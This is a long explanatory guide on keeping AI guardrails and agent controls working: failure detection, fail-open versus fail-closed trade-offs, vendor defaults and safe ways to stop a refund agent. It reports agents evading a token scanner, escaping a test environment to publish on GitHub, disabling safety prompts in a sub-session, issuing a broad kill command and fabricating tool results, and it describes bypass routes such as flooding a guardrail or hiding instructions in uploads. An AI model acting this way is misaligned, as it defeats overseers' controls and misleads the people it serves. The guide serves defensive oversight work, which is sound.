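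A partial fault can take much longer to detect than a complete one. Suppose a classifier on the contractor platforms runs on five servers and one stops screening. An hourly probe has a 20% chance of reaching the faulty server, plus a 4% chance of an ordinary miss on one of the others. Two misses in a row would take about 21 hours to appear on average, and about 70,000 exchanges would go through the faulty server in that time. Sending a separate probe to each server would bring the delay back to two hours at most.

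### Comparing the number of messages with the number of verdicts

Counting verdicts catches partial faults sooner. If the insurer's assistant handles 12,000 messages in an hour, its input guardrail should return 12,000 verdicts. If one server in five had a fault, about 2,400 verdicts would be missing, which would be obvious in the first hourly comparison and probably within minutes. The same comparison would expose a guardrail that an administrator had created but never attached to traffic.

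The assistant should do the counting, because the guardrail's records can be misleading. A slow security service like the one in the Copilot Studio example would log every verdict, including any that arrived late, while the assistant would log how many arrived in time. Similarly, software that uses Azure OpenAI has to count the responses that contain a filtering result, not all successful responses.

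The blog post on Anthropic's risk report recommends a stricter version. Before a request goes ahead, an independent service permanently records the request's task number and the settings version in force. A second program later matches the requests that entered the system with those that left it and treats any gap as a risk. If someone had then used an internal setting on contractor traffic, the record would show which exchanges it affected.

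However, matching counts don't measure the quality of the verdicts, because a classifier that was only guessing would still return 12,000 verdicts an hour.

### When the flags stop coming

A sudden absence of flags is another warning sign, and most organisations already have the data to detect it. How useful it is depends on how many flags are normal. Suppose the insurer's input guardrail usually blocks 1% of messages, or 120 an hour. Ten minutes without a block would almost never happen by chance, so an alarm set to go off then would be quick and reliable.

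The output guardrail blocks far less often, about five refunds an hour. An hour with no blocks would occur by chance about once every five days, and an hour is far too long to wait to detect a failure, so for refunds an alarm on missing flags can only back up the probe.

On Anthropic's contractor platforms, such an alarm might have gone off within a week or two. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about 25 a week. The original classifiers would not have flagged exactly the same ones, and red-teaming tends to come in bursts, but a whole week without flags should have looked strange. About 2.8 million exchanges would still have gone unchecked in that week.

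Many of these alarms compare today's number of flags with last month's and go off when it drops. The classifiers had never run on the contractor platforms, so the number there had always been zero and could not drop. Because logging was also off, there may have been only missing data, which a badly configured alarm treats as normal. The team that launches a new service should therefore set a minimum number of flags from the first day, and the alarm should treat missing data as a failure.

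### Exemptions that expire

People often have good reasons to switch a check off, but then forget to switch it back on. An expiry date on the off setting gives them less to remember. If the setting on the contractor platforms had expired after 30 days, about 12 million exchanges would have gone unchecked instead of 133 million. If it had expired after one day, about 400,000 would have gone unchecked.

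When an exemption expires, the check should come back on automatically, after a warning to whoever requested the exemption. Renewal should require a named person to give a reason and, after the second or third renewal, a different person to approve it. Otherwise staff will renew it with a click every month, and the expiry date will have very little effect. The insurer's engineers might get a day to test a change to the input guardrail. An exemption for the output guardrail should last no longer than the test and apply only to test accounts.

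Instructions need expiry dates as well. The agents on Anthropic's cluster skipped their permission checks because of instructions that, according to ai.rud.is, nobody had revisited. An exemption written into an agent's instructions is easier to forget than one in a settings page, because it won't appear on any list of disabled checks.

### Keeping the log on when the blocking is off

Anthropic would also have had a much better chance of noticing the gap if separate settings had controlled blocking and logging. The classifiers could then have let every message through while still recording the ones they would have stopped. One person could have read all of the roughly 25 messages recorded each week. AISIX, the gateway described earlier, has a monitor setting that records such messages without blocking them.

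The insurer should also give different people control of the two settings. An engineer who is testing the assistant may need to turn off blocking for an afternoon, but has no obvious reason to turn off the log. If the classifier is down and can't produce verdicts, the log should keep the original messages, marked as unchecked, so that staff can review them later.

Logs of this kind contain customers' private data, so keeping them carries a privacy risk. But Willison noted that Anthropic's privacy practices had made its 2025 bugs harder to investigate. The insurer might reasonably compromise by keeping full messages for 30 days and only the counts and verdicts after that, though those messages would be gone if it needed to review them eleven months later.

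### Routes that nobody listed

A probe tests only the route it takes. If Anthropic had sent one through its public products every hour, the classifiers there might have caught every probe for eleven months while the contractor platforms had no protection. Since the February assessment had overlooked those platforms, probably no one would have thought to send a probe through them.

Something similar happened when Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins, which it disclosed in July 2026. US Representative Greg Casar's office asked in a follow-up letter whether the company could affirm that these were the only ones. There was a fourth, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the original search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found them in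 August while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. The earlier search had covered the places where the company believed a model could have reached the internet, while the wider one deliberately included many where it had no particular reason to expect a problem. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

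Outsiders can help if they see more than the organisation's own summary. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's report. Reviewers who see only the report can question its reasoning, but they are unlikely to find a platform that it leaves out.

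The bills from the insurer's AI suppliers are a simpler source of outside evidence. Suppose the insurer's guardrails recorded 9 million requests to Supplier A's main model last month, but Supplier A charged it for 9.4 million. Some of the extra 400,000 may be retries. Others could come from a pilot project that the marketing team launched on the company's account, without guardrails and without telling anyone. Supplier A's bill would not show a project that used a different supplier, so the finance department should also look for payments to AI companies missing from the inventory.

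## Deciding whether traffic stops or passes when a check is unavailable

When one of the insurer's guardrails fails, messages keep arriving at 200 a minute. The software will have handled several hundred before anyone reads the alert, so the insurer has to decide in advance how the software should respond, separately for each check and each kind of request. A question about what a policy covers and a request for $499 go through the same guardrails but can do very different amounts of damage.

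tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* takes the same view. It suggests that a filter removing obvious personal data can probably fail open, with logging, because a few missed cases in ten minutes are recoverable. A classifier that stops people from manipulating an agent into issuing refunds should probably fail closed.

### Five possible responses

When a check is unavailable, the simplest response is to refuse the request and tell the customer why. This stops every attack but also turns away every honest customer.

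Holding the request in a queue until the check returns is less disruptive for customers if the request can wait. A refund often takes days to reach a card, so few people would notice an extra hour. A chat message is harder to hold because the customer is watching the screen and may well give up. Staff also have to clear the queue afterwards.

The software can instead let the request pass and log it for later screening. This suits requests where the insurer can reverse any harm. The insurer could correct a wrong answer about a policy by email the next day, but it can't recover a refund that a fraudster has already withdrawn.

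A fourth option is to use a substitute check, such as a small classifier on the insurer's own server or a set of fixed rules. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, AISIX runs its keyword and personal-data rules inside the gateway, so they don't depend on an outside service. tianpan.co also suggests storing recent verdicts and reusing them when an identical message arrives. That would help with common questions, though probably not with attacks, which vary more. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has two substitutes. If Anthropic's servers don't review a session, the program sends its own requests to a classifier. If the usual classifier model is unavailable from the provider, the program generally uses the model running the session instead.

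Finally, the assistant can keep running with fewer functions. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* covers a plugin that connects agents to an outside scanning service. By default, when a scan fails, the plugin blocks sensitive tools and any tool that writes or edits. lavkushry's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, from a small open-source project, describes a similar rule for when the audit log is full. The software denies high-risk actions and any that would change something, but allows low-risk reads. Anthropic exempts a fixed list of read-only tools from Claude Code's classifier, so Claude Code can still read files when the classifier is unavailable.

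### Time-outs, retries and circuit breakers

The software must first determine that the check is unavailable. If it receives an error message, it treats the check as unavailable immediately. If it receives no response, it does so after a set waiting period, called the *time-out*.

Suppliers set very different limits on how long to wait for a check. Copilot Studio waits one second, and open-appsec's *Setup Behavior Upon Failure* gives three seconds for a firewall that protects websites. LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, waits 10 seconds for one outside guardrail and 30 for another, according to its *PANW Prisma AIRS* and *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*. An unresponsive guardrail would keep about 100 of the insurer's customers waiting at any moment with a 30-second limit, compared with three or four with a one-second limit.

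A limit that is too short counts slow responses as failures. If a healthy guardrail takes more than a second to check one message in 1,000, a one-second limit produces 12 false failures an hour. The insurer should measure response times over a normal week, including the busiest hour, and set the limit above nearly all of them.

A *retry* sends the same request again after a failure. Retrying a screening request is safe, but sending the same refund twice is not. At 200 requests a minute, if 1% fail for brief, unrelated reasons, one retry cuts the failures from 120 an hour to about one. But if the guardrail is overloaded, three retries per message would worsen the overload by raising traffic to 800 requests a minute. One retry is usually enough, after a short random delay so that the repeats don't all arrive together. Retrying doesn't help when the request will fail every time, as it will with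 a wrong password.

A *circuit breaker* stops the software from calling a service that keeps failing. The one in cdot65's *Circuit Breaker* has three states:

1. **Closed.** Every request goes to the scanning service, and the breaker counts consecutive failures.
2. **Open.** After a set number of failures, five in the example, the breaker stops sending requests for a cooling-off period.
3. **Half-open.** When the period ends, the breaker sends a single trial request. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

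Suppose the insurer's input guardrail stops responding at 10:00:00, and the software has a one-second time-out, a 30-second cooling-off period and no retries. A message arrives every 0.3 seconds, so the fifth one times out just after 10:00:02 and the breaker opens. The first trial request goes out at 10:00:32, and another follows about every 31 seconds. In a ten-minute outage, the guardrail receives fewer than 30 requests instead of 2,000. The lighter load gives it a better chance to recover, and customers no longer wait a second for the check to time out.

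Counting consecutive failures works badly when a fault is partial. If one request in five fails at random, a run of five failures takes about 20 minutes to appear on average. A breaker that opens when more than 10% of the last minute's requests have failed would react much sooner. A probe is also a better test than the trial request, because a broken guardrail that approves everything would pass the trial.

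When a breaker is open, the software has stopped calling the check. This is easy to confuse with failing open, but messages may then either pass or stop. In cdot65's version they pass, because the open breaker returns an "allow" result without scanning anything. However, the same developer's guide to failure modes makes blocking the default when a scan fails. A team using both the breaker and this default might find that the first five messages stop and the rest pass, so it should test which setting takes effect. Nokia's *Bypass modes*, written for network equipment, reverses the usual terms, so its "fail to open" option drops the traffic.

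### When failing closed is cheaper

The choice between failing open and failing closed can be written as a comparison of two expected losses. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful and *m* the share of harmful requests that the check catches when it is working. *H* is the harm from letting one harmful request through, and *V* is the loss from refusing one legitimate request.

If the check fails open, the extra harm per request is *pmH* on average, because the check would have missed the other harmful requests anyway. If it fails closed, the loss per request is (1 − *p*)*V*. Failing closed is cheaper when

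pmH > (1 − p)V

or, after dividing both sides by *pmV*,

H/V > (1 − p)/(pm)

With p = 0.001 and m = 0.9, the threshold is 0.999/0.0009, or about 1,110. If turning away an honest customer costs $1, failing closed is worthwhile only when a harmful request would cost more than $1,110. If 1 request in 100 is harmful instead of 1 in 1,000, the threshold falls to 110.

The formula assumes that everyone who is refused tries again once the check is working, so an attacker still has a 10% chance of success. If refused attackers never try again, failing closed also stops the attacks that the check would have missed. In that case, *m* drops out of the formula and the first threshold becomes 999.

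The difference is small for a strong check but can be large for a weak one. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, *m* was 0.89 for the automated check and 0.136 for human reviewers. At p = 0.001, the thresholds are about 1,120 and 7,350. The threshold is higher for human reviewers because there is less reason to stop work when the lost check was catching very little.

An organisation can get a rough answer without knowing *p* and *m* separately. Their product is the share of traffic that the check correctly blocks, which staff can work out from its log by removing the false alarms. The insurer's output guardrail blocks 2% of refunds, so if those blocks are all correct, the threshold is about 49. An average refund is $80. If a refused customer phones the insurer and the call costs it $5, H/V is 16 and failing open looks cheaper. If the assistant holds the refund for an hour instead of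 refusing it, at a cost of perhaps 50 cents in goodwill, H/V is 160 and holding is clearly better.

A substitute can be added to the same calculation. Suppose a small classifier catches a share *s* of what the usual guardrail would have caught and wrongly blocks a share *f* of legitimate requests. Its expected loss per request is

pm(1 − s)H + (1 − p)fV

With s = 0.6, f = 0.05 and the original values of *p* and *m*, using the substitute gives the lowest expected loss when H/V is between about 93 and 2,640. Below that range, letting everything pass gives the lowest expected loss, and above it, refusing everything does. A fairly mediocre substitute is therefore worth having for a wide range of requests.

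### Misuse that rises during an outage

At $5 per telephone call, failing open looked cheaper for refunds, but only because the calculation assumed a normal level of fraud. Fraud may be higher than normal when the check is down. According to tianpan.co, guardrails tend to fail when traffic is unusual, and unusual traffic often goes with abuse.

Attackers may also be able to make a check fail. NeuralTrust, which supplies another guardrail for LiteLLM, warns that the guardrail's fail-open setting applies to every unsuccessful response, including the error for too many requests. An attacker could flood the guardrail with requests until it reached its limit, then send the real attack through unscreened.

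The earlier attacker requests ten refunds a minute at $499 each. A working output guardrail with m = 0.9 would stop about $270,000 of this in an hour. In an hour without an attack, failing closed costs about $1,170 in telephone calls, while failing open costs about $380 in ordinary fraud. Failing closed therefore costs $790 more in a quiet hour but far less during an attack. It is cheaper overall if such an attack happens in more than about one outage hour in 340, and the insurer has no data that could rule out that rate.

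### Harms too rare to measure

The rule is least useful for catastrophes, because it depends on a value of *p* that nobody can measure. Suppose, for example, that none of the 133 million exchanges that went unfiltered on Anthropic's contractor platforms involved serious misuse, and that the later review missed nothing. Under a standard approximation called the *rule of three*, if an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. The true rate of serious misuse would then probably be below about 1 in 44 million.

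If one success by a would-be attacker caused $1 billion of harm, which is surely low for a biological attack, the expected harm from failing open could be as high as $20 per exchange. If the true rate were a thousand times lower, the expected harm would be 2 cents. Refusing a contractor's message probably costs between those figures, so the rule could favour either stopping traffic or letting it pass, and even 133 million exchanges wouldn't be enough to tell which.

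A thousand losses of $100 add the same amount to expected cost as one loss of $100,000, but a company may survive the small losses and not the large one. For harms that an organisation could neither repair nor pay for, it is safer to fail closed, even if failing open has the lower expected cost.

This exception should apply only where the check exists to prevent a particular disaster and the system could realistically cause it. Otherwise, almost every system would have to stop traffic when a check is unavailable, because some disaster is imaginable for almost any of them. For the insurer, a leak of thousands of customers' medical records would probably qualify, but a rude reply would not.

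### Refusals that do harm

*V* is also an average, so a low value can include a few people for whom a refusal is dangerous. Suppose one message in 10,000, or about one an hour for the insurer, comes from someone in crisis, such as a customer writing at night about a life insurance policy after deciding to end their life. If a refusal normally costs 50 cents but the expected harm of leaving this person without an answer is equivalent to $50,000, the average *V* rises to $5.50. Any dollar figure for this harm is crude, but leaving it out treats the harm as zero.

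Filters turn away some people who need help even when they are working. In Microsoft's severity table for content filtering, one example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who is struggling with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The strictest setting filters content at that level. On the support forum Microsoft Q&A, a developer reported that the filter refused a question about whether vaccines cause autism, which the developer's assistant was meant to answer calmly and factually. A check that fails closed would block every customer while it is unavailable, including those who need help.

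An answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025) recommends instructing an agent to recognise signs of self-harm and call a crisis tool. That can't help if the input guardrail is down and refuses the message before the agent receives it. The insurer should put the telephone numbers of a crisis line and the emergency services in every refusal, along with a way to reach its own staff, because the software can't reliably tell who needs them while its classifier is down. The text is fixed, so the software can send it without an AI model.

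### How product defaults differ

An organisation that hasn't made these choices gets its suppliers' defaults, which differ. Azure OpenAI's filter and Copilot Studio's outside security check let traffic pass by default, as described earlier. So does Google's integration of its screening service, Model Armor. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening if the service is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. In blocking mode, it still reports permission and quota errors.

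OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit, software that developers add to their own applications, also passes traffic by default. If a guardrail can't run, for example because its settings name a model that doesn't exist, the toolkit records it as not triggered. A typo could therefore disable a guardrail indefinitely. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this default "Fail-Safe" and the strict alternative "Fail-Secure", and someone skimming the page could easily choose the wrong one.

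LiteLLM's default depends on which guardrail a customer connects. Traffic stops if the Prisma AIRS service is unavailable but passes if Gray Swan's fails. With Fiddler's guardrail for LiteLLM, a request is blocked by default if the service is unreachable, but goes through if the service is reachable and one of its internal checks fails to finish. A customer who wants requests blocked in both cases has to change the setting for unfinished checks.

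Defaults can also change. AISIX used to let requests through when a guardrail's outside service was unavailable, but since version 0.11.0 it has blocked them. The change affects guardrails whose configuration file doesn't state a preference, so after a routine upgrade, an outage could block traffic that would previously have passed unscreened. The fail-open setting on keyword rules had no effect in earlier versions, but newer ones apply it when the gateway can't read a request, which might surprise an engineer who set it years ago. The insurer should write out every setting and repeat its tests after each upgrade.

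### Requests that no guardrail covers

Neither default affects content that never reaches a guardrail. AISIX doesn't screen uploaded or downloaded files, even when an administrator has attached guardrails, and its usage records don't show that the files went unscreened. Google's integration doesn't screen documents such as PDFs, and Copilot Studio skips its outside security check for older "classic" agents, according to Microsoft. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails* describes a plugin that checks only what goes into a model unless an administrator changes the setting. A fraudster who can't get an instruction past the insurer's input guardrail might succeed by putting it in an uploaded bank statement.

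Switching to a standby model can also let requests skip a guardrail. In AISIX, an administrator can put several models in a group for the gateway to choose from. If the administrator attached the guardrail to one model but not to the group, requests sent to the group bypass it, even when the gateway passes them to that model. An insurer that set up such a group to survive outages could unintentionally bypass its own guardrail.

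### Settings in which failing closed has no effect

Traffic sometimes passes even when the check covers the request and the setting is "closed". One cause is timing. Many assistants *stream* a reply, sending it in pieces as the model writes it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode in which the customer receives each piece while the guardrail is still scanning it. If the scan then fails, the software can stop only the remaining pieces. The synchronous mode waits for the scan, which adds some delay.

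cdot65's plugin has a mode in which the model itself decides whether to request a scan. If the model doesn't ask for one during an outage, no scan fails, so there is nothing to trigger the block. The plugin rejects this combination of settings with an error message, which is much better than accepting it silently.

Other products don't always enforce their failure settings. Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept a setting to block on errors but ignore it. Cisco's *Fail modes* mentions an old setting that its software still reads but doesn't enforce on responses. In AISIX's monitor mode, a request proceeds when an outside screening service is unreachable, even if the guardrail is set to fail closed.

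An application using Azure OpenAI's filter has to refuse traffic itself. The same is true in the insurance example from calinl's practitioner's guide, *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, where the filter only labels content and the company's own code decides what to do. If that code treats a missing label as a clean result, it fails open.

The documentation is therefore a poor substitute for a test. The insurer can block the connection to its guardrail in a test environment, send one request of each kind, including one with a file and one that asks for a streamed reply, and see what gets through. It should repeat the test with an expired password, because some products treat a rejected login differently from an outage.

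### Which default is better

The usual argument for failing closed is that people expect it. Another guardrail's developer, penserai, reasons that anyone who turns on a safety check would assume that an unchecked action won't go ahead. API7 gives a similar reason for AISIX's default, and operators who prefer availability must choose it explicitly.

The main objection to failing closed is that the product stops whenever the guardrail does. A guardrail with 99.9% availability, the figure tianpan.co uses, would block a working assistant for about 43 minutes a month. After a few such outages, managers may tell engineers to remove the guardrail, which would be worse than letting it fail open occasionally.

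open-appsec fails open by default so that load or errors don't interrupt traffic. This is reasonable for a firewall in front of an entire website, where nearly all visitors are harmless and the site presumably has other protection. It is less convincing for an agent that can move money, because one harmful request costs more and the guardrail may be the last check before payment.

Failing closed is probably the better default for a supplier to choose, mainly because mistakes are easier to notice. If a check fails closed when it should have failed open, customers complain within minutes and somebody changes the setting. The opposite mistake can go unnoticed for months because customers still get answers. This argument applies only when nobody has chosen a setting for the check. An organisation that has estimated how much harm each kind of failure would cause it has good reason to let some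 checks fail open.

### The insurer's decisions

The decision is least clear-cut for the input guardrail. It blocks 1% of messages, so failing closed is worthwhile when a typical harmful message would cost more than about 99 times as much as turning away a question. If turning away a question costs 50 cents, that threshold is about $50. While the output guardrail is working, it should catch most attempts to turn a manipulated message into a refund, so the harm is probably below $50. But the two guardrails share a classifier, so they are likely to fail together, and the harm could then be much higher.

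For both guardrails, the insurer sets a one-second time-out, one retry, and a circuit breaker that opens when more than 10% of the last minute's requests fail. While the breaker is open, the software follows the table below, which covers only new requests because an agent halfway through a refund needs separate instructions. The software sends little work to staff, because they could review only a small fraction of the traffic.

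| What is unavailable | Kind of request | First response | If that fails or takes too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail only | Questions about policies | Screen with the classifier on the insurer's own server | Pass and log for up to 30 minutes, then refuse |
| Input guardrail only | Refunds | Screen with the own-server classifier; the output guardrail still checks each refund | Hold |
| Output guardrail, or both guardrails | Refunds | Hold at once | Keep holding |
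| Output guardrail only | Replies to customers | Screen with the own-server classifier | Send only answers that staff wrote in advance |
| Both guardrails | Questions about policies | Screen messages and replies with the own-server classifier | Refuse |
| Human approval step | Refunds above $500 | Hold; the claims manager approves urgent ones by telephone | After one working day, stop accepting large refund requests through the assistant |
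| Monitor | Refunds | Continue, with an hourly count of refunds per account | Hold after 4 hours |
| Refund off switch | Refunds | Hold new refunds | Ask the payment processor to stop payments |
| Any guardrail that covers files | Uploaded documents | Refuse the file and ask the customer to type the details | Give the customer a telephone number |
| Any check | Every message the software refuses | Show fixed text with crisis, emergency and staff telephone numbers | Show the same text from a web page outside East |

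## Stopping or restricting agents that are in the middle of a task

Holding new refunds doesn't deal with the ones an agent has already started. The insurer's assistant attempts 240 refunds an hour, or four a minute. If each takes three minutes from the customer's request to the final reply, about 12 are under way at any moment, because the average number of tasks in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one takes (*Little's law* in queueing theory). If the same four tasks a minute took two hours each, about 480 would be in progress when someone pressed the off switch.

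### What an abrupt stop leaves behind

The crudest way to stop an agent is to shut down the server it runs on. Suppose the agent handles the $84 refund in five steps. It locks the customer's payment record so nobody else can change it, instructs the payment processor to send the money, records the refund in the insurer's accounts, notifies the customer, and unlocks the record.

A shutdown after the first step leaves the record locked, so a clerk who tries to help the customer can't open it. A shutdown after the second step is worse, because the money has gone but the accounts don't show it, and a clerk or another agent may well pay the refund again. Some agents might tell the customer about the refund before sending the payment. A shutdown between those two steps would leave the customer waiting for a refund that the agent never sent.

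Other agents may keep running too, because an agent can start *sub-agents* to do part of its work, as one did on Anthropic's computing cluster. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that started a second session of the programming tool Codex from inside its own and unnecessarily turned off the safety prompts in the new session. An operator who ended only the main session might have left the second one running. The same model once had many stuck processes and issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, but it could have destroyed unrelated work running under the same permissions.

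Even stopping an agent quickly may be too late. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment only on the company's Slack, but the model got around the restrictions on its test environment and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants in a public contest had already seen the idea, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

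### The steps of a safe stop

An orderly stop takes five steps:

1. Block new actions. The software between the agent and its tools refuses anything the agent hasn't already begun, including requests to start sub-agents.
2. Finish or undo the steps under way. A plain program does this from a fixed list, because the agent's own account of what it has done may be wrong.
3. Withdraw the agent's credentials, the keys and passwords that give it access to other systems and to the model that plans its next move.
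4. Save the state, including the conversation, every tool call and its result, and anything still locked or unpaid.
5. Tell a named person what stopped, why, and what remains unfinished.

Without the block, the agent could begin new refunds as fast as the program closed old ones. Withdrawing credentials before the clean-up can leave a step half done, for example if only the agent's login can release a lock. But if an attacker controls the agent, staff should withdraw its credentials first and deal with the locks afterwards.

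A persistent agent may look for a way around a blocked action, so blocking actions is not enough on its own. OpenAI's model spent an hour finding the weakness that let it post to GitHub. In another case, a scanner stopped it from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. Anthropic warns evaluators that agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it and become more likely to exceed their limits. Withdrawing access to the model prevents this, because the agent can't plan a workaround without it.

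The second step is much easier if engineers have already built in two features. An *idempotency key* is a unique label on an instruction, so a payment processor that receives the same label twice pays only once. A *compensating action* reverses the effect of an earlier one, such as cancelling a refund before the money leaves. Nowaczyk (2025) recommends both in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*. The chapter also describes a "safe-halt path" for an agent that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles. If any check fails, the agent takes no physical action, gives a short explanation and hands the case to a person. Nowaczyk reports no test of this design.

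### Stopping the refund agent

At 10:00 the insurer's output guardrail misses its second probe in a row, and the software begins a safe stop with 12 refunds in progress. For eight of them, the agent has only read the customer's records. For three, it has locked a record but sent no payment. It has sent the last refund to the payment processor and is waiting for a response.

The software first refuses all further payment instructions. The eight refunds that involve only reading need no repair, so they go into the queue of held refunds. A clean-up program releases the locks on the other three refunds and adds those refunds to the queue. All 11 customers receive the same fixed message confirming that the insurer has their request and hasn't yet sent any money.

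The program uses the idempotency key to check with the processor whether the last refund went through. If it did, the program records the payment, notifies the customer and unlocks the record. If it didn't, the program adds the refund to the queue. If the processor doesn't respond within a minute, the program marks the refund "unknown" and keeps the record locked until a clerk has telephoned the processor, so that nobody pays the refund twice.

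Next, the software withdraws the agent's key to the payment system. Some temporary keys keep working until they expire, even after an administrator cancels the account that issued them. A key that lasts an hour could allow payments for up to an hour after the stop. The insurer should use keys that last a few minutes, or have the payment gateway check permission for each refund. At four refunds a minute, the extra checks would add little load.

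After saving the records, the software sends the payments risk manager a message: "Refunds were stopped at 10:00 after the guardrail missed two probes. Eleven refunds are on hold, and the status of one more is unknown. Check the eight paid since 09:58." Those eight need checking because the guardrail could have failed right after it last caught a probe, at 09:58.

### Agents that carry on when their tools fail

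Stopping the agent ends the task, but if the insurer only removes some of its tools, the agent keeps talking to customers and may tell them things that aren't true. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured how often agents invent results when a tool fails. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made a tool fail in one of nine ways. Each task had another route to the right answer. The agents used Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all weaker than the best models now available.

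Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents found the right answer 45.6% of the time. In another 37.1%, they gave no result or admitted they couldn't get the data. In the remaining 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. DeepSeek-V4 did this least, in 5.5% of runs, and the smaller Llama model most, in 25.9%.

How often the agents fabricated an answer depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, they did so in 38.3% of runs. One agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. When the agents lacked permission to read a file, they fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs, and in most of the others they reported that they had failed.

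The researchers then kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. The agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, about 20% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. So if the insurer disconnects the payment-history tool, the tool should return a clear refusal, because an empty list could lead the agent to tell a customer that there was no second charge in March.

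Agents still fabricate many results after a refusal. If the insurer's agent lost its payment tool and invented results 15.3% of the time, it could wrongly tell about 37 customers an hour that their refund had gone through. The study's tasks mostly involved finding and calculating figures, so the rate for refunds could be very different.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor in which a stronger model watched the agent after an error appeared and sent it corrections. Before the agent gave its final answer, ordinary code checked whether the figures appeared in any tool's output and recalculated some totals. A model then checked whether the agent had answered a different question from the one asked. The full system cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers to 56.3%.

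The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A shortened list of payments produces no error message, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. It also relied heavily on the stronger model, calling it an average of 6.4 times in a run where the agent took 11 steps.

A short instruction to report missing data and never invent a value reduced the overall fabrication rate to 13.7%, with almost no downside. When permission was refused, the rate fell from about 15% to 6%. The instruction didn't help with partial data, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. The insurer could add this instruction whenever it removes a tool. It could also have a program block any reply that mentions a completed refund unless the payment processor has supplied a reference number for that refund.

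### Training a recovery action

In some settings, stopping is dangerous. An agent that stops steering a car as it approaches an obstacle may cause a crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a guardrail called ReGuard to choose a safe action as well as recognise a dangerous one.

Their method starts with a *margin*, such as the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle. A negative margin means that the car has crashed. The guardrail estimates the smallest margin the car will ever have if it takes the best available actions from now on:

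V = max over π of [min over t of ℓ(s_t)]

ℓ(s_t) is the margin at time *t*, and π is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. A car three metres from a wall has a positive margin, but if it needs five metres to turn, *V* is negative and no steering can prevent a crash. The guardrail has to step in while *V* is still positive.

In a driving simulation, Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a monitor that ended the run when it predicted a crash at the next step. The monitor had the lowest crash rate, but only because a run that ends early can't crash later. Agents reached their destination no more often with the monitor than without it. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents tested.

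Adding a separately trained recovery policy to the stopping monitor barely helped. The monitor checked only one step ahead, so it often triggered the recovery policy when it was too late to turn. For the refund agent, it is too late once the payment processor receives the instruction. A monitor that reads the refund log afterwards can warn staff, but by then the agent can't take a safer action instead.

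The same method was less convincing in a simulated shop, where the guardrail had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for the same small model without the training. GPT-4o, a much larger model with no special training, also succeeded with seven. With only eight carts, the two-cart difference is weak evidence that training helped.

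ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover. In the driving tests, it recognised only 56% of the actions from which it would later fail to recover. Training also requires a simulator that realistically shows the consequences of each action, which few companies have. The insurer doesn't need to train anything, because holding the refund is nearly always safe before payment.

### Restricted modes for the refund agent

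Often the insurer can restrict the agent without stopping it. The table runs from the least restrictive mode to the most.

| Mode | What the agent can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action | Propose actions, which a person must approve | Eight staff for refunds alone, at two minutes each |
| Draft only | Prepare refunds but not send them | Up to 240 more refunds in the queue every hour |
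| Read-only | Look up payments and answer questions about them | Staff have to prepare refunds themselves |
| Search-only | Answer from published policy documents | No answers about a customer's own account |
| Off | Nothing; customers see fixed text and telephone numbers | 12,000 messages an hour without a proper answer |

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a proposed framework for governing agents, includes read-only and search-only modes. It also sets out escalating responses to suspicious behaviour: slow the agent's tool calls, pause it, cut it off from sensitive resources, and finally shut it down permanently. For a hospital agent, it suggests a target of stopping unauthorised access to records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. Khan and colleagues plan to test these ideas with 50 to 100 scenarios but report no results, so they haven't shown that the target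 can be met.

The least restrictive mode, approval for every action, may give less protection than it seems to. A clerk who spends two minutes on each refund would make 50 decisions in less than two hours. By their 50th decision in a session, the testers in Anthropic's study were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands. This mode is probably best for short outages or small numbers of requests, with a change of staff every hour.

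Slowing the agent is less disruptive than stopping it. With a limit of one refund a minute, the attacker described earlier would need about 50 minutes instead of five to take $25,000. The limit would also delay at least three-quarters of honest refunds. Slowing the agent would give staff time to investigate an ambiguous alert, but it would be a poor choice for a confirmed attack.

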